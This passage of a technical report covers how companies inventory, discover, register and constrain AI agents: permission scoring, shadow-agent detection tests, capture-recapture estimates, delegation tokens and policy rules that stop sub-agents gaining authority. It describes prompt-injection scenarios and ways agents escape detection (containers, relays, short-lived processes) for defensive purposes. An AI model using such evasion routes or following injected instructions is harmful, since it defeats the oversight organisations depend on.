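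This caution can produce too many warnings. If every agent can use the same shared drive, the program may conclude that almost every agent can do almost everything. Parisel reduces the number by scoring links and ignoring those below a threshold that the company chooses. The score depends on how far apart two resources are in a tree of the organisation:

> distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0 and a department as 1. F ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive ones. Two ordinary resources in different departments are therefore 0.5 apart, and two that share only a department are 0.125 apart. A resource's distance from itself is zero. When one agent writes something that another reads, the link's score is the greatest distance between any resource the first agent can write to and any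 resource the second can read.

The scoring would miss the leak in the example. If the shared folder is the only place where the reporting agent writes and the notices agent reads, the link scores zero, and any threshold above zero removes it. Parisel deliberately gives shared resources a distance of zero and relies on each resource's own controls to govern what passes through it. A company without such controls would do better to keep these links and rank them by the sensitivity of the data the first agent can read.

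Some dangers need two permissions at once, and a path from one node to another does not represent them well. Suppose the company has an onboarding agent that can add new suppliers but not edit existing ones, and an ordering agent that can raise orders with any registered supplier. The onboarding agent alone can add a made-up supplier, but the drafting tool's open-order check blocks payments to it because it has no order. The ordering agent alone can at worst buy unwanted goods from a real supplier. Together, the two agents can create a made-up supplier with an open order. A criminal then only has to email an invoice, because the resulting draft will pass the tool's checks and match the invoice that the approver compares it with.

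*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together. The proof uses rules that apply only when all their conditions hold. Here the rule would be "new supplier *and* open order *and* invoice → payment draft for a made-up supplier". The program starts with the permissions it is given, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results and repeats. It reaches the payment draft only if it is given both agents' permissions.

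An ordinary graph can represent such a rule if someone adds a node for the combination, as Spera acknowledges. Finding out which combinations matter is harder, because no scan can reveal that new suppliers and open orders are dangerous together. Finance departments often have rules that stop one employee from doing both jobs, and these are a good place to start. Spera found dependencies with several conditions in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. Such dependencies are evidently common in work that uses several tools, but the benchmarks do not show how often they cause harm in a real company.

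### What NIST's draft profile asks for

Official guidance is less specific about connections. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It gives separate advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, with a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for each.

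| Entry | What it covers | Advice relevant to agents | Priority for securing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-01 | Hardware | Standard practice | 3 |
| ID.AM-02 | Software, services and systems | Look for AI inside existing products, which may be hard to identify | 2 |
| ID.AM-03 | Network communication and data flows | Separate AI traffic from other traffic | 1 |
| ID.AM-04 | Suppliers' services | Standard practice | 2 |
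| ID.AM-05 | Ranking assets by importance | Create new classifications for AI systems | 2 |
| ID.AM-07 | Data and descriptions of data | Record where data came from and any conditions on its use | 1 |
| ID.AM-08 | Management over the whole life cycle | Maintain data quality, especially where systems make automated decisions | 1 |

The most useful sentence for an agent inventory is in the software entry, where Megas and colleagues write that inventories should include models, APIs, keys, agents and data, together with their integrations and permissions. However, they put it under the use of AI for defence. For securing AI systems in general, they write in the same entry that standard practices apply. A company that read only the advice on securing its own AI could miss the one line that mentions agents and permissions. There seems to be no good reason to list a defensive agent's keys but not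 those of an agent that drafts payments.

The draft suggests sorting data flows into four groups: internal traffic from people, from ordinary programs, and from AI, plus external traffic. This could help a team notice an unexpected agent, but it doesn't show which agent sent a request or for whom. Some flows also fit these groups badly. For example, when the drafting tool looks up a bank account, an ordinary program sends the request, but because a model chose to call the tool.

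NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a meeting in May, reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft. In response, NIST plans to say more about agents, preferably by adding advice to selected entries instead of writing a separate section. Its examples include a unique identity for each agent, an inventory of the tools and connectors that agents can use, and clear boundaries between test and live systems. NIST had planned to publish the next draft in 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which carries the project's new name, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft.

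### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software or an AI system, with their versions and origins. Companies use software bills of materials (SBOMs) to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models as well as ordinary software packages, and SPDX 3.0 has sections for AI and datasets.

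Governments have encouraged this extension to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 position that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. CISA and its partners updated the general SBOM requirements in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI system's bill of materials in May. Its seven groups cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. One element describes how data moves between components, and its examples include outside APIs and the protocols that agents use to communicate. A supplier could therefore use these elements to describe the invoice agent's main data flows.

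The format does not require the supplier to say how much the agent may do without a person. The working group recognised that autonomy is important for security and considered an element for it, but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently. The list also has no dedicated element for each credential's rights. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

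Dutta and Moharir scored several kinds of bills of materials on 16 features, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. Ordinary SBOMs scored 1, AI bills of materials 1.5, machine-learning bills of materials 2 and the researchers' own format 14. The first three all scored zero for tool permissions, human approval, credentials and communication between agents. The missing permissions and approvals are a real problem, since a company cannot calculate effective permissions without them. But a large gap in total scores was almost inevitable, because the researchers chose the features themselves and most concern what agents may do. The zero for communication between agents also looks too harsh now that the G7 list mentions it.

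Other proposals from 2026 address different parts of the gap. Wang and colleagues' program reads source code and maps the links between agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules. It takes about 14 seconds for a typical project, so a company could run it at every release. It covers only Python projects that use one of five agent frameworks, and excludes finished products such as Claude Code and agents from low-code platforms. It can also miss tools that a project attaches while running. Li and colleagues instead use an OpenClaw plugin to record the agent as it runs, but this works only where a company can install such a plugin and trust its records.

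The names of these proposals can be confusing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* uses "Agent Bill of Materials" for a concept that has no software implementation yet, while Li and colleagues use the same name for their graph. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes agents that update a bill of materials by watching which components a program loads. One of those agents is called MCP, but it records a program's environment and initial dependencies.

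None of these formats is yet an obvious standard for agents. Dutta and Moharir suggest leaving software packages and models in their existing bills of materials and linking to them from the agent's record, so that the same information isn't maintained twice. The company still has to get current access rights from its own mail, register and payment systems, because a supplier's bill of materials doesn't include the permissions the company granted after installation.

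## Finding agents and tools that nobody registered

A team can record an agent only after someone notices that it exists. If the purchasing clerk never mentions the low-code agent that updates suppliers' bank details, the invoice company's inventory won't include it. Discovery means looking for agents, tools and connections in technical evidence instead of waiting for people to declare them. Teams can look on employees' computers, in records of who granted access to what, in network traffic, in cloud platform consoles and in source code.

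### Processes and configuration files on endpoints

Endpoint discovery uses a program on each laptop or server. Canale and Soulis wrote one for Windows, Agent Detector, which they describe in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). It checks running processes and their network connections, installed programs and editor extensions, settings that name MCP servers, and Windows' records of recently used programs. Microsoft's Defender collects similar information. According to Microsoft, it lists the version, user and device for each agent it finds, along with any MCP servers it detects in the settings.

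Well-known products are easy to find this way. On one of the researchers' machines, Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence that Agent Detector looks for. A short Python agent left only two, a connection to a model provider and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Windows also recorded that Python had run, but it does that for any Python program.

Products that look for named agents will miss home-made ones. Microsoft (2026) lists 23 supported products and extensions for Defender's local discovery and says the Shadow AI page in its office administration console covered seven agents in August.

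Configuration files show what an agent could load, which may differ from what it uses. The version of Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis tested reads these files only in the user's profile, so it misses MCP servers that a project declares in its own folder. Old files can also mislead. An earlier version of the tool reported leftovers of a Copilot command-line agent because another Copilot component had started using the same folder.

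### OAuth grants, API keys and service accounts

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one application access to their data in another without sharing a password. The service that holds the data keeps a record of each grant, with the application, the person who agreed and the permissions. Okta (2026), which sells identity software, combines these grants with signals from the browser to show which AI tools can reach which data. At the invoice company, the grants might show that an unfamiliar application can read the clerk's mailbox, even if the application runs in a cloud the company cannot inspect.

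A grant does not show whether the application is an agent. A calendar add-on can require the same permissions, so someone has to look up the publisher or ask the employee. The grant may also remain after the employee stops using the agent, since people rarely withdraw access.

API keys and service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) usually provide less information. The system that issued a key can often show who created it and when it was last used, but any program with a copy can use it. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, kenhuangus recommends comparing these records with the agents that other methods find. TraceForce, which sells discovery software, sponsored the article, but the advice doesn't depend on its product. If a key was active yesterday and no known program uses it, the team should ask the key's owner what used it.

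This method misses agents that need no new credential, such as a script that runs under an employee's existing login.

### Network traffic to model providers

A company can look for unregistered agents by comparing the destinations of its outgoing traffic with a list of AI services. Agent Detector's list has 184 entries, including companies that resell access to other companies' models. Traffic logs can reveal home-made agents as well as commercial ones, because both usually need a model from an outside provider.

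A match shows only that some device contacted the provider. If an unapproved script runs on the same server as the invoice agent and calls the same provider, the two look alike in the log. Agents that use a model on the laptop send no such traffic, and laptops outside the office may bypass the company's network. An agent can also reach the provider through a relay, a server with an unrelated name that passes requests on.

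Decrypting the traffic reveals more, because Microsoft's Global Secure Access can then recognise MCP messages by their format and find remote servers that are on nobody's list (Trent, 2026, *Going Deeper*). An organisation using it has to install a program on each device, route the device's internet traffic through the service and let the service decrypt it. The service still misses local MCP servers, because the messages they exchange with the agent stay inside the machine.

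Researchers can also identify some agents without decrypting their traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) works out which agent someone is using from patterns in encrypted traffic. Its F1 score, which combines missed agents and wrong identifications, is 0.866 out of 1, according to Canale and Soulis. The paper presents this as a threat to users' privacy, and a company that used the method on its staff would have to consider the same objection. The method learns from the traffic of agents that the researchers ran, so it would probably not recognise a script that an employee wrote last week.

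### Management interfaces of cloud and software platforms

Discovery software can also read the records that platforms keep of the agents they host. Microsoft says Defender can collect these records from its own Copilot Studio and Foundry, and from Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. This is probably the best way to find the clerk's agent, but it works only for accounts that the company controls and has connected to the software.

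Consoles with similar labels may list different things. Trent describes a Microsoft customer whose Copilot page showed 122 MCP connections while the security dashboard showed 5 MCP servers. The Copilot page listed connectors available to staff, whether or not anyone used them, and Microsoft turns many of these on by default. The dashboard listed servers that Defender had detected and classified. Both numbers could be correct, but neither was the total, because programmers may have other servers in configuration files on their laptops.

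### Source code and build pipelines

A code scan searches the company's repositories and its build pipeline, the automated steps that turn code into a running program, for agent frameworks, tool definitions and MCP settings. It can find an agent before it first runs and show which tools the agent has, as Wang and colleagues' program does for Python projects.

Ordinary security scanners are poorly suited to finding unregistered agents and tools. *Agent Audit* (2026) reports that Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL have no built-in way to recognize an agent's tools or MCP settings, and presents a scanner that does. No code scan will find low-code agents or uncommitted scripts, and a scan may find agents in a repository that nobody runs.

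Code scans are also weak at finding data flows between tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) points out that a model can combine two independent tools at runtime, for example by passing a file from one to the other, even though neither tool's code mentions the other. The researchers' scanner predicts such combinations from what each tool accepts and produces. It generated 27,123 warnings for 10,121 MCP servers, including 8,422 about chains of tools. Analysts checked warnings by hand for only a sample of servers, so the totals include unconfirmed warnings.

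### What each method can find

The table compares the methods with the six sources of change described earlier.

| Source of change | Endpoint | Grants and keys | Network traffic | Platform interfaces | Code scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | Sometimes, while it runs locally | Rarely; it usually shares credentials | Model calls, but not which agent made them | If the supplier shares activity records | Stored definitions only |
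| Script or recipe that an agent keeps | Scripts, mostly while they run | If it has its own key | If it calls a known AI service | If the platform stores it | If someone commits it |
| Plugin, skill or MCP server | Good for supported products | Remote servers that use OAuth | Remote servers only | Centrally managed ones | Those in project settings |
| Agent on a low-code platform | Rarely | Often, if it reads company data | Rarely; it runs in the supplier's cloud | Good on connected platforms | Rarely |
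| AI feature in an existing product | Rarely | If it asks for new permissions | Rarely, if it runs at the supplier | Sometimes, in settings | No |
| Link through shared memory or files | No | Shows who could read and write | No | Sometimes, through access logs | Sometimes, if the code names the file |

Scans help least with the last two sources, so for those a team has to rely mainly on suppliers' release notes and the permissions in the inventory graph.

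### A test on one workstation

Nobody independent of the software's makers seems to have published a test of how well it detects agents. The closest is Canale and Soulis's test of their own detector. They wrote 12 small agents that contacted real AI services or stand-ins, and ran them alongside nine harmless workloads. Three of those workloads were "behavioural twins", copies of an agent script that contacted an ordinary service, such as a library of Python packages, instead of a model.

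Agent Detector was compared with three simpler rules. One matched the file names of known products. The other two matched any program that had an encrypted connection and had started a shell, but one of them was limited to programs that run scripts, such as Python. The table counts a detection if it occurred in at least three of five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
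|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 |
| Script runner, connection and shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program, connection and shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The file-name rule could not detect any of the test agents because none was a known product. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector avoided these false alarms by also checking whether the program was contacting an AI service.

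Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would work in normal use. The researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, and they scanned seconds after each agent started, whereas the detector normally scans once an hour. That delay matters because many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated sites, and the detector relies on Windows' temporary record of recently used site names to tell them apart. In a separate experiment, it could no longer identify any of these connections after five minutes, although the agents were still connected.

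The researchers also scanned 40 times at random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts, and found it 15 times. They missed an agent that used a relay written into its code. The tests used 12 artificial agents on one computer, so they don't give a detection rate for a real company, but they do show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a laptop has no agents.

### Agents that are hard to find

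Containers can hide agents from monitoring software on the laptop. kenhuangus describes a TraceForce demonstration in which Claude Code ran inside a development container, with one MCP server for GitHub and another for memory. Ordinary monitoring software outside the container would show only an encrypted connection and Docker, the program that runs containers. Similarly, Canale and Soulis found that all four detectors missed an agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows.

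The remedy in the demonstration is to install a discovery program in every container as it starts. This may be unnecessary on a Linux server, because containers share the host's operating system and an administrator can list their processes from outside.

Agents built on personal accounts are harder to find. An employee can build an agent on a private automation account and paste in a company password or key. The agent then doesn't run on a company device or appear in a company console. The company's best chance of finding it is to check the systems that hold its data for new OAuth grants and for logins from cloud providers that the company does not use. If the employee copies files to the private account by hand, even these traces are missing.

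An agent that uses a person's credentials, as the clerk's agent might, is hard to tell apart from that person in the logs. Edits at three in the morning, or forty edits in a minute, suggest a program but don't prove that it contains an AI model. kenhuangus warns that such an agent may keep running after its owner changes jobs. The company should ask departing employees what they have automated and check which programs still use their accounts.

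Periodic scans miss agents that start and finish between scans. Agent Detector, for example, missed one that ran for five seconds. Continuous logging could catch many of these agents. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record each new process, its connections and the site names it looks up. A rule could then flag any process that looks up an AI service and starts a shell, even if the process has ended by the time anyone reads the log. Canale and Soulis suggested this approach but did not test it, and it would produce much more data than an hourly scan.

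### Merging sightings into one asset

Several methods may find the same agent, so the team first has to decide what counts as one agent to avoid duplicate entries. Microsoft says Defender treats each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code in 15 project folders on one person's laptop is a single entry. This is sensible for counting installations but less suitable for a data-flow diagram, because each folder can load different MCP servers. The entry should therefore list the servers for each folder separately.

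The next step is to match sightings by an identifier that rarely changes. For MCP servers, Trent recommends identifying a remote server by its web address and a local one by its start command plus its package or file path. Names are unreliable because two employees may call different servers "github". If two agents use the same remote server with different credentials, the inventory needs to list one server with two connections, because the permissions may differ.

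The clerk's agent might appear in three places:

- The low-code platform lists an agent with its own identifier and names the clerk as its creator.
- The mail system lists an OAuth grant that lets an application read the clerk's mailbox.
- The supplier register's log lists changes to bank details under the clerk's login.

A program can merge the platform entry and the grant if both contain an application identifier that belongs only to this agent. Some grants identify only the platform, and merging on that identifier would combine every agent the clerk had built there. The register's log contains no agent identifier, so the team could compare the times of the changes with the agent's run times, then ask the clerk to confirm the match.

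The merged entry should keep the original sightings, with their dates and sources, so that someone can undo the merge without repeating the search if the match turns out to be wrong.

### Estimating how many agents both methods miss

Once a team has merged its sightings, it can use the overlap between two methods to estimate how many agents neither found. Ecologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, used it to count active internet addresses, and give the simplest formula:

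> N = M × C / R

M is the number the first method finds, C is the number the second finds, R is the number both find, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose an endpoint scan finds 400 agents, a network log finds 300, and 120 appear in both. The network log found 30% of the scan's agents (120 of 400). If it also found 30% of all agents, the total is 300 / 0.30 = 1,000. The formula gives the same total, 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000. Together the two methods found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different agents, so 420 remain unseen.

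This assumes that being found by one method doesn't change an agent's chance of being found by the other, but both methods tend to find the same easy-to-find agents. A popular product on an office laptop has a recognisable file name and contacts a well-known provider, while both methods may miss a home-made script that uses a relay. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and because the estimate divides by the overlap, the total is too low.

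Suppose the same 580 agents consist of well-known products and home-made scripts.

| Kind of agent | Endpoint scan | Network log | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known products | 300 | 180 | 108 | 500 |
| Home-made scripts | 100 | 120 | 12 | 1,000 |
| All agents in one calculation | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 |

Estimating products and scripts separately gives 500 products and 1,000 scripts, or 1,500 agents in total, so 920 are unseen instead of 420. The single calculation is too low because 108 of the 120 agents found by both methods are products, which makes both methods look better at finding scripts than they are. Zander and colleagues also split their data into groups for this reason, though some differences will remain within any group.

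The overlap also becomes too large if one method's findings are added to the other's. For example, an analyst might investigate every laptop that the endpoint scan flags and add the results to the network team's list. Epidemiologists have the same problem when one clinic refers patients to another and both clinics' lists go into the estimate. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that such referrals can seriously bias even the more advanced models. The team should therefore run the estimate on what each method found before the analysts exchanged results.

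A third method helps to test the assumption. If OAuth grants provide another list of agents, the team can divide that list into agents the network log also found and agents it missed. If the endpoint scan found a much larger share of the first group than of the second, this suggests that the scan and the log favour the same agents, and a statistical model can partly correct for it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources. Zander and colleagues used seven to estimate how many addresses were in use. Sending test messages to every address revealed about 525 million, and all seven sources together revealed 714 million. Their model estimated 950 to 1,090 million, which they thought was probably still too low.

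Two methods that cover different places cause the opposite error. An endpoint scan and a low-code platform's console may have almost no agents in common. The formula then gives a total that is far too high, or no total if the overlap is zero. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With lists of 40 and 30 agents, three matches give an estimate of 400 and two give 600.

Mistakes in merging change the estimate. If the team in the main example failed to recognise 30 of the 120 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. If it instead wrongly merged 30 pairs, the estimate would fall to 800. Both methods must also count the same kind of thing over the same period, because a scan that counts installed products and a log that counts instances have no meaningful overlap.

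No calculation can include agents that neither method could ever find. If the endpoint scan and the network log cover only company laptops, the estimate excludes agents on personal cloud accounts. A team that reports "about 1,000 agents" should therefore say that the figure covers only company laptops, and that the real number on those laptops is probably higher.

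## Registering agents and recording which agent created them

Discovery can only find agents that already exist. A company can also withhold an agent's credentials until it has an entry in the registry, the list of agents and components approved to run. ABT Labs, which publishes a guide to agent identity, states the rule as "No registry entry means no credentials". An agent without credentials can still run and write text, but it can't open the company's mailbox or draft a payment.

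This is a form of admission control, and it covers only credentials that the company issues. If the purchasing clerk gives a low-code agent the clerk's own password, the supplier register will accept it without a registry check. The company therefore still needs discovery to find unregistered agents, although registration leaves fewer of them to find.

### Starting a sub-agent

Until now the invoice agent could not start other agents. Suppose the company wants it to start an attachment reader, a sub-agent that opens the files in one email and returns the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. That way, the agent exposed to any hidden instructions in an attachment will have no tool for drafting payments.

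The finance manager first approves a new version of the invoice agent's definition, which permits this one kind of sub-agent, and a definition for the attachment reader. After that, software can handle each start:

1. The invoice agent asks the registry service to start an attachment reader for a particular email. The request states the task, the tool needed (the mailbox tool) and for how long.
2. The service checks the request against the company's policy. The invoice agent's entry must be active, its approved definition must permit an attachment reader, and it must itself have the access it is requesting. The policy also allows only one attachment reader per email and no further sub-agents below it.
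3. If the request passes, the service writes an entry for the new instance, naming the parent instance, the task, the definition version, the department it acts for and the expiry time.
4. The service issues a credential that works for five minutes, only with the mailbox tool and only for that email.
5. The attachment reader returns its three fields and stops. The service closes the entry and cancels the credential, which would soon have expired anyway.

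The service writes the entry before issuing the credential, so that a crash between the two steps leaves a harmless entry without an agent instead of an agent without an entry. These entries, perhaps 400 a day, go in the instance log, linked to the registry entry for the attachment reader's definition. The service should also log refusals. If the invoice agent ever requests a sub-agent that can release payments, someone should find out which email it had just read.

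The procedure fails if a parent agent can share its credentials with a sub-agent. Claude Code's sub-agents, for example, inherit most of their parent's access, so they may never need to request anything. The software that runs the agents has to give each instance its own credential and prevent sub-agents from using their parent's. When sub-agents run on a supplier's computers, the company depends on the supplier to do this.

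Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often leave API keys unprotected in settings files and logs. It adds that short-lived agents are common, but that not everyone realises their credentials should be short-lived too. If a thief copies the attachment reader's five-minute credential after two minutes, they can use it for only three more, and only to read one email. However, if a very long attachment takes more than five minutes to read, the agent has to request a renewal and pass the policy check again.

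Prompt injection is still a risk because a hidden instruction can make the sub-agent return a false amount, which the invoice agent will act on. The drafting tool's check against the open order is therefore still necessary.

### Carrying the delegation chain in a token

The registry entry names the attachment reader's parent, but the mailbox tool may not be able to look up the entry on every call, so the credential can also name the parent. Many systems use tokens as credentials. A token is a short piece of signed data that a program presents with each request. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, extends OAuth with a way to exchange one token for another.

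In the example, the registry service sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server. The subject token shows whom the work is for, which is the finance department, and already lists the invoice agent as the one acting. The actor token identifies the attachment reader. The service also names the tool and the access it wants. If the server agrees, it returns a new token with contents like these:

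```
{
  "sub": "finance-department",
  "aud": "mailbox-tool",
  "scope": "read:message-8841",
  "exp": 1796382300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "attachment-reader/run-3",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent/run-212" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the only service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "act" fields, called actor claims, hold the delegation chain. The outermost one identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that passed on the task. A third agent would add another layer. The server signs the whole token, so an agent can't remove its parent from the chain without invalidating the signature.

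RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no actor claim and the log shows only the finance department. The company has to decide whether to allow this. It also has to decide whether the new token should have less authority than the old one, which the RFC does not require. Under the RFC, nested actors are information only, so the mailbox tool should not base its decision on them. If the company wants to refuse requests that passed through a particular agent, the authorisation server has to decline to issue the token.

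A single delegation chain doesn't work well for some agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people within one task, and that delegation works differently between organisations. An agent that prepares one report from three managers' files would need a separate token for each manager. A bank that received the token above could check the signature, but couldn't access the registry that shows who approved the attachment reader.

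Identity products have begun to support these exchanges. FusionAuth, which sells login software, added RFC 8693 in version 1.70 for agents that act on behalf of users. Newer standards are less settled. According to NIST, people working on a specification called Transaction Tokens are exploring how to carry authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that it narrows at each step. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes these standards. The meeting included a session on tracing delegation between agents.

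Flanagan also considers how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A full chain can reveal to every service along the way which employee requested something and how the company divides up its work. The company can put codes in the token instead of names and keep the record of what each code stands for in its own registry.

### Why a child should have no more authority than its parent

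If a sub-agent could have more authority than the agent that started it, the parent could use it to bypass its own limits. For example, the invoice agent cannot release payments, but if it could start a sub-agent that can, a hidden instruction could trigger a payment by causing the invoice agent to start that sub-agent.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, turn this principle into rules that a program can apply. They describe each agent's policy as a list of parts, including its tools, the data it may use and its budget, and define how to combine the parent's list with the child's. For tools (T) and budget (B), the rules are:

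> T = T(parent) ∩ T(child)
>
> B = min(B(parent, remaining), B(child))

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both". The table applies the rules to the attachment reader, using invented budgets and adding a file converter to the reader's definition. The security profile describes how strict the controls are, so a high profile adds checks but gives no extra access.

| Part of the policy | Invoice agent | Attachment reader's definition | Attachment reader as started |
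|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | High | Medium | High |
| Tools | Mailbox, supplier lookup, payment drafting | Mailbox, file converter | Mailbox |
| Data | Invoices, supplier register | Invoices | Invoices |
| Budget | $0.50 left | At most $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Human approval | For every payment | None | For every payment |
| Records to keep | Tool calls | File hashes | Tool calls and file hashes |

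Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each of the two original policies, and no stricter than it must be to satisfy both. They prove this separately for each part of the policy. The tools that two agents share are always among the tools of each, and the smaller of two budgets never exceeds either. Because the rule is applied again each time an agent starts, authority can never grow along a chain of agents.

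Budgets need another rule when a parent starts several children. The invoice agent has $0.50 left, so three attachment readers with $0.20 each would each pass the test but could spend $0.60 together. The researchers therefore require that the parent's share and all the children's shares add up to no more than what remains. The software has to reserve each share before the next child starts, or two children could claim the same money.

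The table shows a drawback of the rule for tools. The attachment reader loses its file converter because its parent, the invoice agent, doesn't have one. The company could give the invoice agent a converter too, but the agent would have it only to pass it on. Making the converter a separate service with its own owner and checks would probably be better. The drafting tool already works this way, since it can read bank details that the invoice agent cannot.

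Narrowing also limits what several children can do together. If all their permissions come from the same parent, their combined permissions are no wider than the parent's. This limit does not cover agents with different parents, such as the onboarding and ordering agents described earlier.

The researchers tested their software on 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke at least one policy, and compared it with a simpler system that used staff roles and a list of permitted tools.

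| Result | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Permitted actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Handovers that weakened the security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The software stopped or held all 104 attempts to get around a restriction by using a sub-agent. This result is less impressive because the rule makes such an escape impossible if the software applies it correctly and has the right facts, and because the researchers wrote the test cases themselves. The 44 forbidden actions that got through are more informative, because they show that even a policy check backed by a mathematical proof depends on an accurate inventory. Tripathi and colleagues attribute them mainly to incomplete or wrong descriptions of tools, documents and commands,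 and in one case to an out-of-date record of a service.

### The guidance of six national agencies

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend most of this procedure in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity and to maintain a trusted registry that ties each identity to an authorised role. Systems should deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and someone should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running.

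The agencies say agents must not change their own privileges, and must not start unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. Credentials should expire when the job ends. The agencies also want a central service to check authority on every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that a system checked only at startup. If the finance manager suspends the invoice agent at noon, its next tool call should fail, even if its token is valid until 12:05.

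The guidance does not specify how often to compare the registry with the running agents, or what to do about differences. The organisation that runs the agents has to keep the registry current, but the advice on registries is in a section written mainly for developers, which a company that buys its agents could easily skip.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent is arguably outside that limit, since it deals with payments and one of its tools reads bank details. The company's best defence would be that a person releases every payment, but the agencies would probably still want a stronger reason for using an agent at all.

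### NIST's project and the commercial registries

NIST is working on more practical instructions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. The project would produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. One candidate standard is SCIM, which lets one system create, update and revoke identities in others. The invoice company could use it to remove a retired agent's accounts from several systems at once.

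The paper consists mostly of questions, some of which a company also faces when it designs a registry. Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only as long as a task? How can anyone define the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are hard to predict? Can permissions change automatically when an agent gets a new tool? The first project covers agents inside an organisation, but not those from untrusted outside sources.

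By August, NIST had used public comments to list common bad habits, such as sharing passwords with agents. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The practice guide does not seem to be out yet. According to *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST also plans a set of security controls for agents, which will draw on more than 500 responses to a separate request for information.

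Companies that want a registry can now choose from many products. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 tools in mid-November, two of which were open source or had an open-source edition. The index checks its descriptions against public sources such as vendors' websites, and it marked several well-known products as still awaiting lab tests.

The products do different jobs. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, described earlier, is close to the procedure above. Aembit keeps agents from holding credentials for other systems. Since October it has also given each employee's personal agents their own identities, tied to that employee, with short-lived credentials that the company can revoke separately. BeyondTrust's product searches laptops for agents and MCP servers and can enforce rules before an agent acts. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*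 (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware.

Vendors may use "registry" for a list that has no effect on access. A buyer can check by registering a harmless test agent, deleting its entry and seeing whether its next tool call fails. If the call succeeds, the product is an inventory, which is still useful but cannot block unlisted agents.

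### Comparing the registry with what is running

Reconciliation means comparing the registry with what discovery finds and resolving each difference. A program first matches the two lists by a stable identifier, then compares the details of each matched pair. Every agent ends up in one of four groups.

| Outcome | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The invoice agent runs with its approved instructions, tools and permissions | Record the date of the check |
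| Listed but absent | The registry contains a travel-booking agent that no method can find | Check when it should next run, then suspend it or correct the search |
| Running but unlisted | The clerk's agent edits the supplier register | Find its owner, limit its access, then register or stop it |
| Running but different | The invoice agent has a fourth tool | Find out who made the change, then approve or reverse it |

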